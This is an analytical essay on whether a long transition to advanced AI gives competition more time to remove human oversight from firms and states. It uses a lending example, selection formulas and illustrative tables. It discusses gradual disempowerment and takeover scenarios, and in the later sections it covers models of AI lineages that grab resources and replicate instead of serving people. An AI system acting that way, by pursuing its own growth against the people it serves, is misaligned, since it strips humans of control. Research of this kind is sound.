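# Transition length and competitive selection against human oversight

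## The argument and what it assumes

The transition to advanced AI is the period from AI that assists people to AI that can do nearly all economically and militarily important work. Nobody knows how long it will last. Many people who worry about AI would like it to last decades, to give people time to notice and correct mistakes and stay in charge. An objection drawn from economics and evolutionary theory is that a longer transition also gives firms and rival states more time to compete, and competition may favour organisations that leave people out of their decisions.

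Suppose two lenders offer the same small-business loans and use the same AI system to score applicants. At the first, a loan officer reads every file and can overrule the system in either direction. The second has let its loan officers go. The first lender has to pay its officers, takes two days to answer applicants instead of two minutes, and, if the system has become better than the officers at assessing risk, loses a little money whenever an officer overrules it. The second can therefore charge slightly less. Some borrowers switch to it, its profits fund more lending the next year, and the cycle repeats. The share of loans on which a person can overrule the system falls, even though nobody at either firm decided that people should have no say over credit and the AI does what its owners ask.

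The loan officer holds a *costly decision role*, meaning a human role in a decision that makes an organisation slower, more expensive or less accurate than a rival without it. A *round* is one occasion on which competition moves resources between organisations. For the lenders, it is each year's shift of borrowers and profits. For a state, it might be a budget year or a war. A practice becomes more or less common through *selection* when organisations that use it grow, shrink or disappear at different rates from those that don't. If the first lender survives by copying its rival and dismissing its officers, the change comes from *imitation* instead.

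### A transition lasting decades

Researchers usually discuss the length of the transition as "takeoff speed". The Global Priorities Project, a research group, defined this as the time from AI near human level to AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas, or else to a world where AI does almost all economically productive work. It called a takeoff slow if it took years or decades. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 scheme, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) restates, a "slow" takeoff takes decades to centuries, and one that takes months to years is only "moderate". The same review distinguishes takeoff, the speed at which capabilities improve, from diffusion, the speed at which existing capabilities change the economy. The two lenders compete over diffusion, so they would keep competing even if AI stopped improving.

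Most proposals for a slower transition would slow the improvement of AI systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Another benefit would be more time for public deliberation. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Others want a much longer slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that getting the risk very low takes many years of slowdown and probably an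 international agreement.

These authors chiefly fear AI systems that escape human control. Even if a slowdown solved that problem completely, the two lenders would be in the same position as before. The slowdown might even give them more to compete over. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about Plan A, freezing AI at today's capabilities would still bring a transformation on the scale of the internet over 20 years. Plan A itself includes economic growth of about 85% by 2032–33, although nations in the scenario also cap growth. It also lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, which adds competitors as well as time to compete.

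### Three levels of human involvement

*Human oversight* means that people hold roles in which they can understand, approve, change or stop important decisions. A firm or state can have human oversight at three levels, and can lose it at one while keeping it at another.

- People do the work. At a lender, they collect the documents and judge the risk.
- People approve decisions. A loan officer must agree before the money goes out, or a military officer before a weapon fires.
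- People hold final authority. A board can withdraw the scoring system, and a parliament can change the law on lending.

A bank can have software do all its analysis and still keep its oversight if its officers can understand a decision and refuse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for civilisation as a whole. More automation does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, which requires that people lose meaningful influence and permanently lose any realistic means of regaining it.

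The levels do depend on one another, though, because people who have stopped doing the work may forget how to judge it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions come to treat human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and delegate more, which reduces human capacity until people can no longer contest machine decisions. An approver may then still sign off on decisions without being able to block them, and counting signatures would not reveal this. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, asks what good oversight does when the overseers do not understand what is happening and expect to lose their jobs if they slow things down.

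Final authority looks safer, since a board that meets six times a year delays very little. But *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that boards remain essential as long as humans are at least competitive at certain tasks, including monitoring, and that as machines improve, the erosion of oversight is "just a matter of time". That conclusion seems hasty for boards. A board that sets aims and seldom intervenes costs a firm much less than having an officer review every loan, so competition puts less pressure on the firm to remove it. The board may, however, lose the ability to tell whether the firm is still pursuing those aims.

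### Gradual disempowerment

The general thesis behind the objection comes from Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. *Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in many small, competitive steps, without a sudden takeover. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today for two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, which gives whoever runs them a reason to keep people reasonably well off. AI that does the same work better removes this dependence, and people's deliberate steering weakens too. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has little incentive to secure its citizens' representation. Losses in one area then spread to others,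 as when corporate wealth buys political influence, until the loss of human influence is effectively irreversible.

Mowshowitz accepts the conclusion but doubts that taxation matters so much. He argues that ordinary people have leverage mostly because they can strike, rebel, or not be there to do the work if rulers ignore them. AI takes that leverage away as well. He also points out that the thesis does not require the machines to disobey, misunderstand their instructions, revolt or collude.

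Kulveit and colleagues write that decision-makers at all levels will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who give in will eventually displace those who resist. This is the paper's most important claim for the question of duration, but "eventually" could mean five years or a hundred. The paper argues for the claim from mechanisms and does not measure the effect. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, co-author David Duvenaud describes the research as being at a "beta" stage. Research on actual use of AI has begun to address the thesis. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in people's use of language models, but links this to the thesis only conditionally: *if* teams of people and AI whose output departs from human values outcompete people working alone, important work may drift away from those values.

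A "gradual" transition can still be quick. Mowshowitz expects the process to take few years and cites the writer Benjamin Todd's estimate of five to ten. Someone could accept the whole thesis without having a view on whether a thirty-year transition is worse than a three-year one.

### The five premises

The essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* comes closer to an argument about time. It grants the optimists partly aligned AI, defences that catch dangerous systems, and an agreement that protects the Earth. But it argues that people and machines can copy and modify digital minds, that some lineages of those minds will grab resources, and that no central authority exists to stop them. Evolution then favours those lineages, and ordinary humans die out some 10 to 80 years later, unless somebody builds permanent safeguards before selection has eliminated the AIs that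 would support them. The author reports "tons of model uncertainty" and considers 80 years very unrealistic.

That essay concerns the survival of the species. The argument about human oversight in firms and states is narrower and needs less exotic assumptions. It has five premises:

1. Human oversight is costly. An organisation that keeps people in its decisions is slower, dearer or less accurate than a rival that does not.
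2. The cost lasts. Better tools, training and procedures do not bring it down to nothing during the transition.
3. Competition removes those who bear the cost. Customers, investors and military rivals take resources from them until they shrink, disappear or give up the practice.
4. The effect adds up with time. Each round starts from the losses of the round before.
5. Regulation cannot cancel the effect for decades. Laws that require human oversight lapse, fail in practice or stop at a border where rivals do not have them.

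It follows, if all five hold, that a longer transition leaves less human oversight at its end than a shorter one.

Two of these claims, that oversight is costly and that competition removes those who maintain it, do not depend on the transition's speed. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect much the same pressures in a very fast transition. They argue that explosive growth could encourage societies to hand over their functions to AI step by step, and could lead conscientious actors to lower their standards to keep up.

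Transition length matters to the argument because of its claims that the cost lasts, that losses add up, and that regulation cannot hold for decades. Suppose the second lender's loan book grows 2% a year relative to the first's. From an equal start, it is about 6% larger after three years and about 80% larger after thirty. *Cumulative selection*, the yearly gap in logarithmic growth rates summed over the period, measures this build-up. Its extreme result is a *selective sweep*, the near-complete replacement of one practice by a more competitive one. If the cost of loan officers disappears in year ten, the build-up stops then. A law that protects loan officers for five years and then collapses makes a five-year transition safer than a thirty-year one, but a law that never works gives no such reason to prefer the shorter transition.

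Even if all five premises hold, a short transition protects oversight better than a long one only if it ends in a lasting settlement, reached while people still have authority. Lenders will keep competing once AI can do nearly all important work. Without such a settlement, a short transition only postpones the same competition until after the transition, when the machines are more capable and the human officers more of a burden. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that anyone has such a settlement to offer. He thinks the alternatives to letting AIs take charge are worse or severely unstable, except for not building superintelligence at all.

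Calendar years are also a poor measure of how much selection occurs during a transition. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes events near the limits of intelligence as running hundreds or thousands of times faster than people are used to. A fast transition might then include as many rounds of selection as a slow one, which would make the objection to long transitions much weaker.

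### The opposite hypothesis

A longer transition may instead protect human oversight. Over thirty years, the first lender can learn which loans need an officer's attention, perhaps one in fifty, and buy tools that cut the review from two days to ten minutes. The second lender has more time to make a mistake an officer would have caught. Legislators can watch both lenders, hear complaints, test and revise a rule, and eventually require every lender to give a human a real veto, whereas a three-year transition might end before they voted on a first bill. Under that requirement, neither lender would gain by dropping the veto.

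The gradualist position, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* traces to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that capabilities will improve continuously and visibly, giving people years to observe them, develop safety measures and adapt governance. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without becoming anything like a separate species. If the comparison holds, the history of earlier technologies is a fair guide to how institutions will cope with AI. Institutions often needed decades to catch up with those technologies.

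*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that speed itself also makes a transition more harmful, as some economists argue happened with the China Shock, the surge of Chinese imports that put many American factory workers out of work. Courts, regulators and democratic procedures may not keep up. Rapid change might also give political elites a sharp but temporary increase in power, which they could use to capture institutions. That would threaten final authority directly, because a small group could take it from everybody else within a few years, long before a 2% growth gap had much effect on loan officers.

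The evidence on this side is no firmer than on the other. The mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has measured their combined effect on human oversight during such a transition. Extra time also helps only if people use it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of later ones. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* describes a scenario in which everyone knows that AI needs extensive safety measures, as with nuclear power plants, perhaps after a Chernobyl-scale disaster. But it considers it more plausible that people will get used to AI gradually and dismiss the warnings as alarmist.

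The September 2026 endorsements are modest evidence that fierce rivals can at least agree in public to go slower, even to their own disadvantage. But they concern building frontier models, which few companies do. Mowshowitz considers limits on the *use* of AI far harder to coordinate, because every competing firm and state would have to accept them.

Someone who holds the opposite hypothesis can accept that oversight is costly today and that those who bear the cost are at a competitive disadvantage. The dispute is over whether the cost lasts and whether rules can offset it. On both questions, the order of events matters as much as the total number of years. A thirty-year transition helps the first lender if review becomes cheap in the first ten years, but does it little good if the law that would have protected its officers arrives in year twenty-eight, when few officers who know how to review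 a file are left.

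## How selection adds up over time

The premise that losses build up from round to round rests on the arithmetic biologists use for two strains of bacteria competing in one flask, which needs only the growth rates of the two groups. Here, H is the total size of the organisations that keep human oversight, and D is the total size of those that have dropped it. Size can mean loans, sales or soldiers, as long as it means the same for both groups.

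### From growth rates to shares

Suppose the organisations with oversight grow at a rate g a year and the others at g + s. Both are logarithmic growth rates, meaning yearly changes in the natural logarithm of size, which for small numbers are close to ordinary percentages. The gap between them, s, is the *selection coefficient*. After T years the two groups have grown to

H(T) = H(0)·e^(gT)

D(T) = D(0)·e^((g + s)T)

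Dividing H by D gives the odds, O, which is the amount of business under oversight for each unit of business without it. The common rate g cancels, leaving

O(T) = O(0)·e^(−sT)

The share under oversight is O/(1 + O).

Because g cancels, the result is the same whether the industry is growing or shrinking. A lender with loan officers can grow every year and still lose market share. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, criticises biologists who divide one growth rate by the other instead of subtracting. The ratio makes selection look faster in a slow-growing population, although the same gap in growth rates changes the odds at the same speed in any population.

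Suppose overseen lenders start with 90% of lending, which is odds of 9 to 1. If s is 0.10, the odds after five years are 9 × e^(−0.5), or about 5.5, and their share is about 85%. After thirty years the odds are 9 × e^(−3), or about 0.45, and their share is about 31%. If s is only 0.02, they still hold about 83% after thirty years. All shares calculated from this formula are illustrations that use round values of s. How large s is in real markets is a separate, empirical question.

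The total effect of selection depends only on the product of s and T, so thirty years with s at 0.02 is equivalent to six years with s at 0.10. Someone who thinks competitive selection against oversight is weak can therefore accept the formula and still not worry much about a long transition.

Each year, the share under oversight falls by roughly s multiplied by that share and by the share without oversight, so the loss is largest when the two shares are equal and small when either group is rare. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) uses the same equation for competing behaviours among traders, where the better-performing behaviour spreads through imitation and flows of capital. With s at 0.10, overseen lenders lose 5.5 percentage points in the first five years but 12 points between year 15 and year 20. Small losses in the first few years of a transition are therefore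 weak evidence that selection is weak.

A complete selective sweep takes much longer than the loss of a majority. At s = 0.10, the overseen share falls from 90% to 50% in 22 years, but takes 92 years to fall from 99% to 1%. For the sweep to finish in 30 years, s would have to be about 0.31, a very large gap for one management practice to cause year after year. Growth differences alone are more likely to reduce human oversight during a transition than to eliminate it.

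Even a tiny advantage, though, can lead to near-total replacement if it lasts long enough. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the spread of farming as an example of competition producing a result that nobody chose. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over land, even though early farmers were sicker and worse nourished. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. If their share of the population fell from 99% to 1% in 3,000 years, the formula gives an s of only 0.003 per year.

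### A cost that changes

A constant s is unrealistic for AI. While a scoring system still makes mistakes that a loan officer would catch, dismissing the officer may gain a lender nothing. The advantage appears as the system improves. When s changes from year to year, cumulative selection, S(T), takes the place of s × T:

O(T) = O(0)·e^(−S(T)), where S(T) = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T

Years in which oversight pays, perhaps because a rare failure ruins lenders that dropped it, count as negative and reduce the sum.

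The order of the years does not change the sum. Ten years at 0.10 and twenty years at zero, in either order, leave the share at about 77%. Order could still matter for reasons outside the formula, such as the loss of officers who know how to review a file.

Now suppose the competitive disadvantage of oversight, s, grows as AI progresses, rising evenly from 0 to 0.10 during the transition and staying at 0.10 afterwards. Its average during the transition is 0.05, so it adds up to 0.25 over a five-year transition, which leaves the overseen share at about 88%. Over a thirty-year transition it adds up to 1.5, which leaves the share at about 67%.

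A thirty-year transition spends six times as long at each level of capability as a five-year transition through the same stages. If the level of capability determines s, the slower transition accumulates six times as much selection, whether or not capability rises evenly. This is the simplest mathematical form of the objection to long transitions.

### Equal capability or equal date

The 88% share above is for year 5, when the fast transition ends, and the 67% share is for year 30, when the slow one ends. After year 5, overseen lenders in the fast world face the full gap of 0.10 for another twenty-five years, which adds 2.5 to the sum. By year 30 their share has fallen to about 37%, compared with 67% in the slow world.

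| Overseen share, starting from 90% (illustration) | 5-year transition | 30-year transition |
|---|---|---|
| At year 5 | 88% | 90% |
| When the transition ends | 88% | 67% |
| At year 30 | 37% | 67% |
| At year 60 | 3% | 9% |

A slow transition looks worse than a fast one when the two worlds are compared at the same level of AI capability, but better when they are compared at the same date. From year 30 onwards, the slow world runs 12.5 years behind the fast one, and human oversight is heading for zero in both.

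Which comparison is right depends on whether people settle control for good when the transition ends. If they do, competition over oversight stops then, and the equal-capability comparison (88% against 67%) is the right one. Assadi explains that advanced AI might make such a settlement possible because AI systems that enforce the rules could store complicated instructions without copying errors, need not age or die, and could be reset to an earlier state if their goals drifted. Humanity would count as having chosen its future if some group of people had once decided what those goals should be. That group could be small, so a settlement need not keep ordinary people in charge.

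Without a settlement, the equal-date comparison is the fairer one, because a fast transition only brings forward the years in which oversight costs most.

Nobody knows in advance which case will apply, but we can calculate how much more likely a slow transition must make a settlement to be the better choice. Suppose a settlement freezes the overseen share at its level when the transition ends, and that without one the share eventually falls to nothing. The expected long-run share is then the chance of a settlement multiplied by the share at that moment. Since 88 is about 1.3 times 67, the slow transition gives a higher expected share if it makes a settlement more than about 1.3 times as likely. If a five-year transition had a 50% chance of ending in a settlement, a thirty-year transition would need about 66%. Extra time for negotiation could plausibly make that difference. But after a slow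 transition, fewer organisations would still have people in a position to insist on a settlement. The share of business under oversight is also a crude guide to who would write the terms, since a parliament could keep final authority over lending long after officers had stopped reading most files.

The distinction resembles Bostrom's between state risks and step risks. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk grows with the time spent in some condition, as the chance of an asteroid strike does. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. The entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. But loss of oversight through competition is more like a state risk, because each year of the transition adds to it. If competition continues after the transition, there is still a state risk, which is higher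 per year, and a fast transition reaches it sooner.

The advantage of slowness at equal date also depends on oversight becoming a greater competitive disadvantage as AI improves. Suppose instead that better AI makes review easier, for example by explaining its decisions well, so that s falls evenly from 0.10 to zero over the transition. The fast world reaches year 5 at 88% and stays there. The slow world takes thirty years to bring s to zero, by which time it is at 67%, so it does worse on both comparisons. Slowness helps if review becomes easier because people learn through practice and reform, which take calendar time and would happen at the same pace in either world. A long transition lets people finish learning before AI reaches its most competitive level.

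### How long a rival needs to overtake

The formula treats growth as perfectly regular. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyzes growth that also depends on chance. In its model, lineages of AI systems, such as model families, compete for computing power and other resources. One generation is a cycle of training and deployment lasting roughly three months to a year. Some systems spend part of their resources on services to people, which Lo and Zhao call alignment, and others spend everything on replicating themselves.

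Their Lemma B.1 says how long a better-growing but rarer type needs to overtake another. Let z₀ be the starting size of the better type divided by the starting size of the other, a number below 1. The expected time until the better type is at least as large is then no less than

ln(1/z₀) ÷ (growth advantage)

The growth advantage is the difference between the two types' expected logarithmic growth per generation. If z₀ is the starting ratio of the better type to the other, the logarithm of that ratio must rise by ln(1/z₀) before the two are level. It rises on average by the growth advantage each generation, and the last generation usually takes it slightly past level. The average number of generations needed is therefore at least ln(1/z₀) divided by the growth advantage, although luck can make the better type draw level sooner in a particular history.

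The lemma is about AI lineages, and applying it to firms or states is an analogy. If lenders that have dropped oversight hold 10% of the market, z₀ is 10/90, or one ninth, and ln 9 is about 2.2. With an advantage of 0.10 a year, they need at least 22 years on average to overtake the overseen lenders, and with 0.02 at least 110. If they start from 1% of the market, z₀ is 1/99 and the two bounds rise to 46 and 230 years. Cutting the starting share tenfold roughly doubles the bound here, while cutting the advantage fivefold multiplies it by five. In three of these four cases, a thirty-year transition would end before these lenders overtook the overseen ones.

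Some of Lo and Zhao's simulations are slower still. In these, people stop restricting which AI systems can replicate but still give helpful systems some preference when restoring them after failures. In three cases, the aligned share of behaviour would eventually settle at 48%, 20% and 38%, but it averaged at least 87% over the first human generation, which spans fifty AI generations. The share typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, to come close to its final value. The last part of the adjustment is very slow because behaviours near the best one grow almost as fast as it does.

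The analogy with organisations fails in an important respect, because a lineage in this model keeps its inherited behaviour, while a lender's board can dismiss its loan officers next month. In the companion paper *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) call the extra delay caused by a good type's initial rarity the "seed penalty". They show that this delay can become arbitrarily long under selection alone, but stays bounded once the badly adapted can learn and pass on what they learned. Imitation can likewise spread a practice through an industry long before its first users outgrow everyone else.

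### Rounds per year

A steady disadvantage in every generation works much faster than those slow adjustments. Lo and Zhao consider the case where people help all AI systems alike, so that alignment brings no reward, and aligned systems lose 5% to their rivals in each generation. After 50 generations, the ratio of aligned systems to rivals has fallen to 0.95^50, or about 8% of its starting level. The number of generations matters as much as the loss in each, since 25 generations in the same period would leave 28% and 120 would leave 0.2%.

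For organisations, the yearly s is the gap per round multiplied by the number of rounds in a year. A round may last a month for lenders repricing loans, several years for companies planning factories, and decades when it is the time between major wars. Chevin points out that a selection coefficient per hour, measured in bacteria, cannot be compared directly with one per day, measured in worms. A researcher measuring s for loan officers would likewise have to choose a period first. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* calculates s by taking the logarithm of the odds at two dates, subtracting the earlier from the later, and dividing by the time between them. If the overseen share fell from 90% to 85% over five years, the yearly s against oversight would be about 0.09. That figure would include lenders that changed their practice as well as those that shrank.

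AI could speed up the rounds. If software agents renegotiate contracts every day, a lender that waits two days for an officer's signature may miss several of them. Suppose an industry goes from one round a year to six, and each round still moves as much business as before. A five-year transition would then contain thirty rounds and do as much damage to oversight as a thirty-year one at the old pace, so the advantage of a short transition at equal capability would disappear.

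However, faster rounds raise the yearly s only if customers, capital or territory also change hands faster. Splitting a yearly competition into twelve monthly ones leaves s unchanged if a twelfth as much business changes hands each month. Some of these transfers are slow for reasons that AI does not remove. A borrower with a ten-year fixed loan, for example, may not shop for another until it ends. The pace of competition could therefore rise sixfold in online advertising but barely change in mortgages.

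### Whether a cost becomes a growth gap

The formula assumes that an organisation with higher costs keeps growing more slowly for as long as its costs stay higher. Evidence on firms gives some reason to doubt this. Geroski's *The Growth of Firms in Theory and in Practice* surveys econometric work and reports that most of it suggests company size follows a random walk, in which past growth does little to predict future growth. Some firms have persistently lower costs than others, so if lower costs brought consistently faster growth, those firms' past growth should help predict their future growth.

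Knudsen, Levinthal and Winter (2017), in *Systematic Differences and Random Rates*, offer a way to reconcile the two findings. In their simulated industry, new firms draw their costs at random, enter if they can make a profit, and leave if their costs rise above the market price. Each firm knows that producing more will lower the price, so it grows only until it reaches a target output, which is larger for firms with lower costs. Growth differences are systematic early in the industry's history, while efficient newcomers are still expanding and the highest-cost firms are leaving, but growth is close to random once the industry matures.

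A firm's target output in this model is proportional to (P − c)/P, where P is the price and c is the firm's cost per unit. At a price of 1.00, a lender with a unit cost of 0.80 aims for an output two thirds larger than that of a lender whose loan officers raise its unit cost to 0.88. Once it reaches that size, it stays two thirds larger, and the lender with loan officers loses no further business unless the costs or the price change.

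If competition over oversight works this way, the final share depends on how large the cost gap becomes, and hardly at all on how many years it took to open. A five-year and a thirty-year transition that end with the same cost gap would lead to much the same share once firms had adjusted. The five-year transition would look better on the day it ended only because firms had not finished adjusting.

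This weakens the objection to long transitions more than a small s would, because it removes the link with duration altogether. Duration matters again if cheaper lenders use their extra profit to gain further advantages, such as better software or takeovers of rivals, or if AI keeps reshaping industries so that they never mature. Both seem likely for at least part of the transition. It would still be a mistake to treat a 10% cost gap as an s of 0.10 for thirty years.

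The gap can also close as the overseen group shrinks. Suppose 40% of borrowers will use only lenders that let them appeal to a person. Once the overseen lenders' share of borrowers has fallen to 40%, only those customers are left, and the share stops falling. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* describes a similar effect, in which one behaviour's advantage shrinks as it spreads, and selection can settle at a mixture where neither behaviour earns more. Such customers could protect oversight in a long transition as well as in a short one, as long as they still prefer it and can afford it.

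### Few competitors

With only a few competitors, chance can matter more than selection. *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud, 2024) measured the volatility of yearly growth for 24,233 listed US companies between 1961 and 2020. Volatility, roughly the standard deviation of a company's yearly logarithmic growth, averaged 0.479, and was 0.219 even for the largest companies, the top one of 25 size groups. An ordinary yearly swing for a very large company is therefore about twice an s of 0.10 and eleven times an s of 0.02.

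For two companies of that size, one with human oversight and one without, the difference in growth rates has a standard deviation of about 0.31 a year if their fortunes are independent. Good and bad years partly cancel, so the effect of luck grows only with the square root of time, while the effect of selection grows in proportion to time. The effect of selection equals one standard deviation of luck after about ten years if s is 0.10, and after about 240 years if s is 0.02. After thirty years, the company with oversight would have outgrown the other in roughly 36% of cases if s is 0.02, and in about 4% if s is 0.10. These percentages assume normally distributed growth, but real companies have more extreme years than a normal distribution predicts.

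With a hundred equally large companies on each side instead of one, the effect of luck on each side's average is ten times smaller, and an s of 0.02 outweighs it in under three years. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide for thousands of lenders. But among a handful of frontier AI developers or great powers, lucky inventions, bad investments and changes of leadership could easily outweigh a small disadvantage from human oversight.

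Luck does not favour either practice on average, but it can permanently eliminate one. If only two large states keep people in military decisions and both collapse for unrelated reasons, the practice disappears with them even if it put them at no disadvantage. A longer transition allows more time for such accidents, but also more time for any real advantage of either practice to outweigh chance.

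### Technical change that outruns selection

A selective sweep can end early when the winning practice stops being useful. Assadi argues that rapid technical change has had this effect in recent history. Preparing for the last war, for example, is a mistake only because the next war is so different. An institution suited to one level of technology has little time to spread before the technology changes again. Many practices that look like competitive handicaps therefore survive, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. If technical change slowed, selection would again have time to remove such handicaps, so their survival today would be a poor guide to the future.

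Selection has more effect in a slow transition because each level of AI lasts longer. If there are ten equally long levels, for example, each lasts six months in a five-year transition and three years in a thirty-year one. Firms might gain by dropping a particular kind of review at one level, with s at 0.10, but find that the review pays for itself again at the next, where the AI takes on more complicated work and makes costlier mistakes. By the end of the level where dropping the review pays, the overseen share would fall from 90% to 89.5% in the fast transition and to 87% in the slow one. If that level lasted thirty years, the share would fall to 31%, and many firms might no longer have anyone who remembered how to do the review.

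Biology supports part of this argument. *Fluctuating Environments Maintain Genetic Diversity through Neutral Fitness Effects and Balancing Selection* describes an experiment with a large collection of yeast strains, each missing one gene. Populations in a constant environment lost much more of their diversity than populations whose nutrients changed periodically. Some strains were among the fittest or the least fit over short periods, but stayed in the population because they became more and less common as the nutrients changed.

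But changing conditions protect a practice only if it is an advantage in some conditions and a disadvantage in others. *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* (McEnany and Good, 2026) describes two extremes. When conditions change much faster than selection acts, a mutation's average advantage across conditions determines whether it spreads. When they change much more slowly, its advantage in current conditions does. If human oversight is a 10% disadvantage at every level of AI, its average disadvantage is also 10%, and rapid AI progress doesn't protect it. Assadi's point helps oversight only if oversight is an advantage at some levels and not at others.

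Even if removing oversight brings no advantage on average, selection may still favor it. McEnany and Good study the range between the two extremes, in large populations where many new mutations compete at once. In their simulations, mutations that did very well in one environment and badly in the other were sometimes 10 to 100 times as likely to take over as all-round mutations with the same average advantage. While they were ahead, carriers of these mutations had more chances to pick up other useful mutations, which they kept when the environment changed. A lender that dismissed its loan officers while that was profitable could gain in a similar way. It could spend the extra profit on data or on buying competitors, and it would still own these when oversight became worthwhile again.

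## Elimination, imitation and deliberate choice

The odds formula assumes that no lender ever changes its practice. In reality boards do change it, so human oversight can disappear in three ways. Lenders with human oversight may shrink or close (elimination), they may copy rivals that operate without it (imitation), or their leaders may foresee the pressure and dismiss the loan officers before losing any business (deliberate choice).

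*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a case of imitation among web browsers. Users left Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which had a reputation for being slow and insecure. Microsoft issued its final version in 2022 and turned to Edge, which is built on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. By imitating a competitor, Microsoft could stay in business after its own browser failed.

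Copying is easy to add to the formula. Suppose overseen lenders start with 90% of lending and grow 2% a year more slowly than the others. Each year, every overseen lender also looks at one other lender, picked at random in proportion to size, and if that lender has no loan officers, copies it half the time. Copying then raises the yearly rate at which the odds fall from 0.02 to about 0.52. The last row of the table has no copying, but half of the overseen lenders dismiss their officers at the start because they expect to have to do it later.

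| Overseen share, starting from 90% (illustration) | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth differences only | 89% | 88% | 83% |
| Growth differences and copying | 40% | 5% | almost 0% |
| Half drop oversight at the start, then growth differences only | 43% | 40% | 31% |

With copying, a five-year transition is much safer than a ten-year one, but a thirty-year transition is hardly worse than a ten-year one, because almost all the oversight is gone by year ten. With foresight, most of the loss comes before the transition has properly begun, whether it is short or long. The faster copying and foresight work, the less further loss the extra decades of a long transition cause. This weakens the objection to long transitions, but it is little comfort because the oversight is lost anyway.

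Quick copying also makes the past matter less. If a new law or a change in customers' tastes made loan officers profitable again, lenders could copy one another in rehiring them, as long as there were still trained officers to hire. The overseen share would then depend on the present incentive rather than the sum of all past ones, and conditions at the end of the transition would matter more than its length.

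### How much faster learning is than elimination

In their companion paper on adaptation, Lo and Zhao compare the speed of selection with that of learning and of deliberate search. In their model, one of two actions succeeds in each generation, and those who took the other leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest when a share p of its members take it. A lineage in which a share f take it loses some growth each generation, equal to

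p·ln(p/f) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Lo and Zhao call this loss "growth regret". They change p permanently and count the generations until the whole population's regret has fallen to a given fraction of its starting value. In their main example, p rises from 0.40 to 0.60, and only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in a way that suits the new conditions.

| Mechanism | How the population adapts | Long-run rate at which regret shrinks | Generations to remove 99% of regret |
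|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Well-adapted lineages outgrow the others | 2Δ | about 145 |
| Lamarckian | The others also learn, and pass on what they learned | −2·ln(1 − λ) | 22 |
| Agent-directed | They also try out variants of their behaviour and keep the best | −2·ln(1 − λ) + 2G | 6.2 |

Here Δ is the growth advantage of the adapted lineage, about 0.081 per generation. λ is the fraction of the remaining gap that learning closes in each generation, set at 0.10, and G is the extra gain from search. The figure of 6.2 generations is for a single variant per generation, which can close at most half the gap. With ten variants, it falls to 3.9.

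Lo and Zhao prove this ranking of long-run rates on the condition that λ > 1 − e^(−Δ), which is about 0.078 in the example. Their proof for the average time needed covers only sufficiently strict targets. The example barely meets the condition, yet learning takes 22 generations and selection alone takes 145, mostly because the adapted lineage starts out so rare. If λ were 0.05, selection alone would have the faster long-run rate, because slow learners improve enough to avoid being replaced but take a long time to finish improving.

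Elimination of firms corresponds to the Darwinian case. Imitation is closer to the Lamarckian one, although lenders learn from rivals, whereas Lo and Zhao's lineages learn from their environment. A board that runs pilot schemes and keeps the cheapest is doing something like agent-directed search. If a generation were a budget year, elimination would take far longer than a thirty-year transition, learning would finish within it, and search would take slightly longer than a five-year transition. The parameters are illustrative, so these figures don't measure how fast real lenders change, but the difference in speed between the mechanisms is large enough to take seriously.

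Faster adaptation need not reduce oversight. Lenders with officers can use the same learning to make reviews cheaper, and if they succeed, they have less reason to copy competitors. The outcome also depends heavily on what managers measure. Lo and Zhao find that when search is guided by a wrong target, more search only brings the agent to that target sooner. If the best behaviour in their example is 0.60 but the evaluator's target is 0.55, their formulas imply that the agent's regret as measured by its evaluator eventually halves in under a generation, while selection takes about 68 generations to halve the population's true regret. A board that judges a pilot scheme by this year's costs could similarly dismiss its officers within months, even if they would have paid for themselves over twenty years, and it might take decades of competition to reveal the mistake.

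### Selection among AI systems and among their users

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, focuses mainly on selection among AI systems themselves. His argument starts from three conditions for natural selection formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin.

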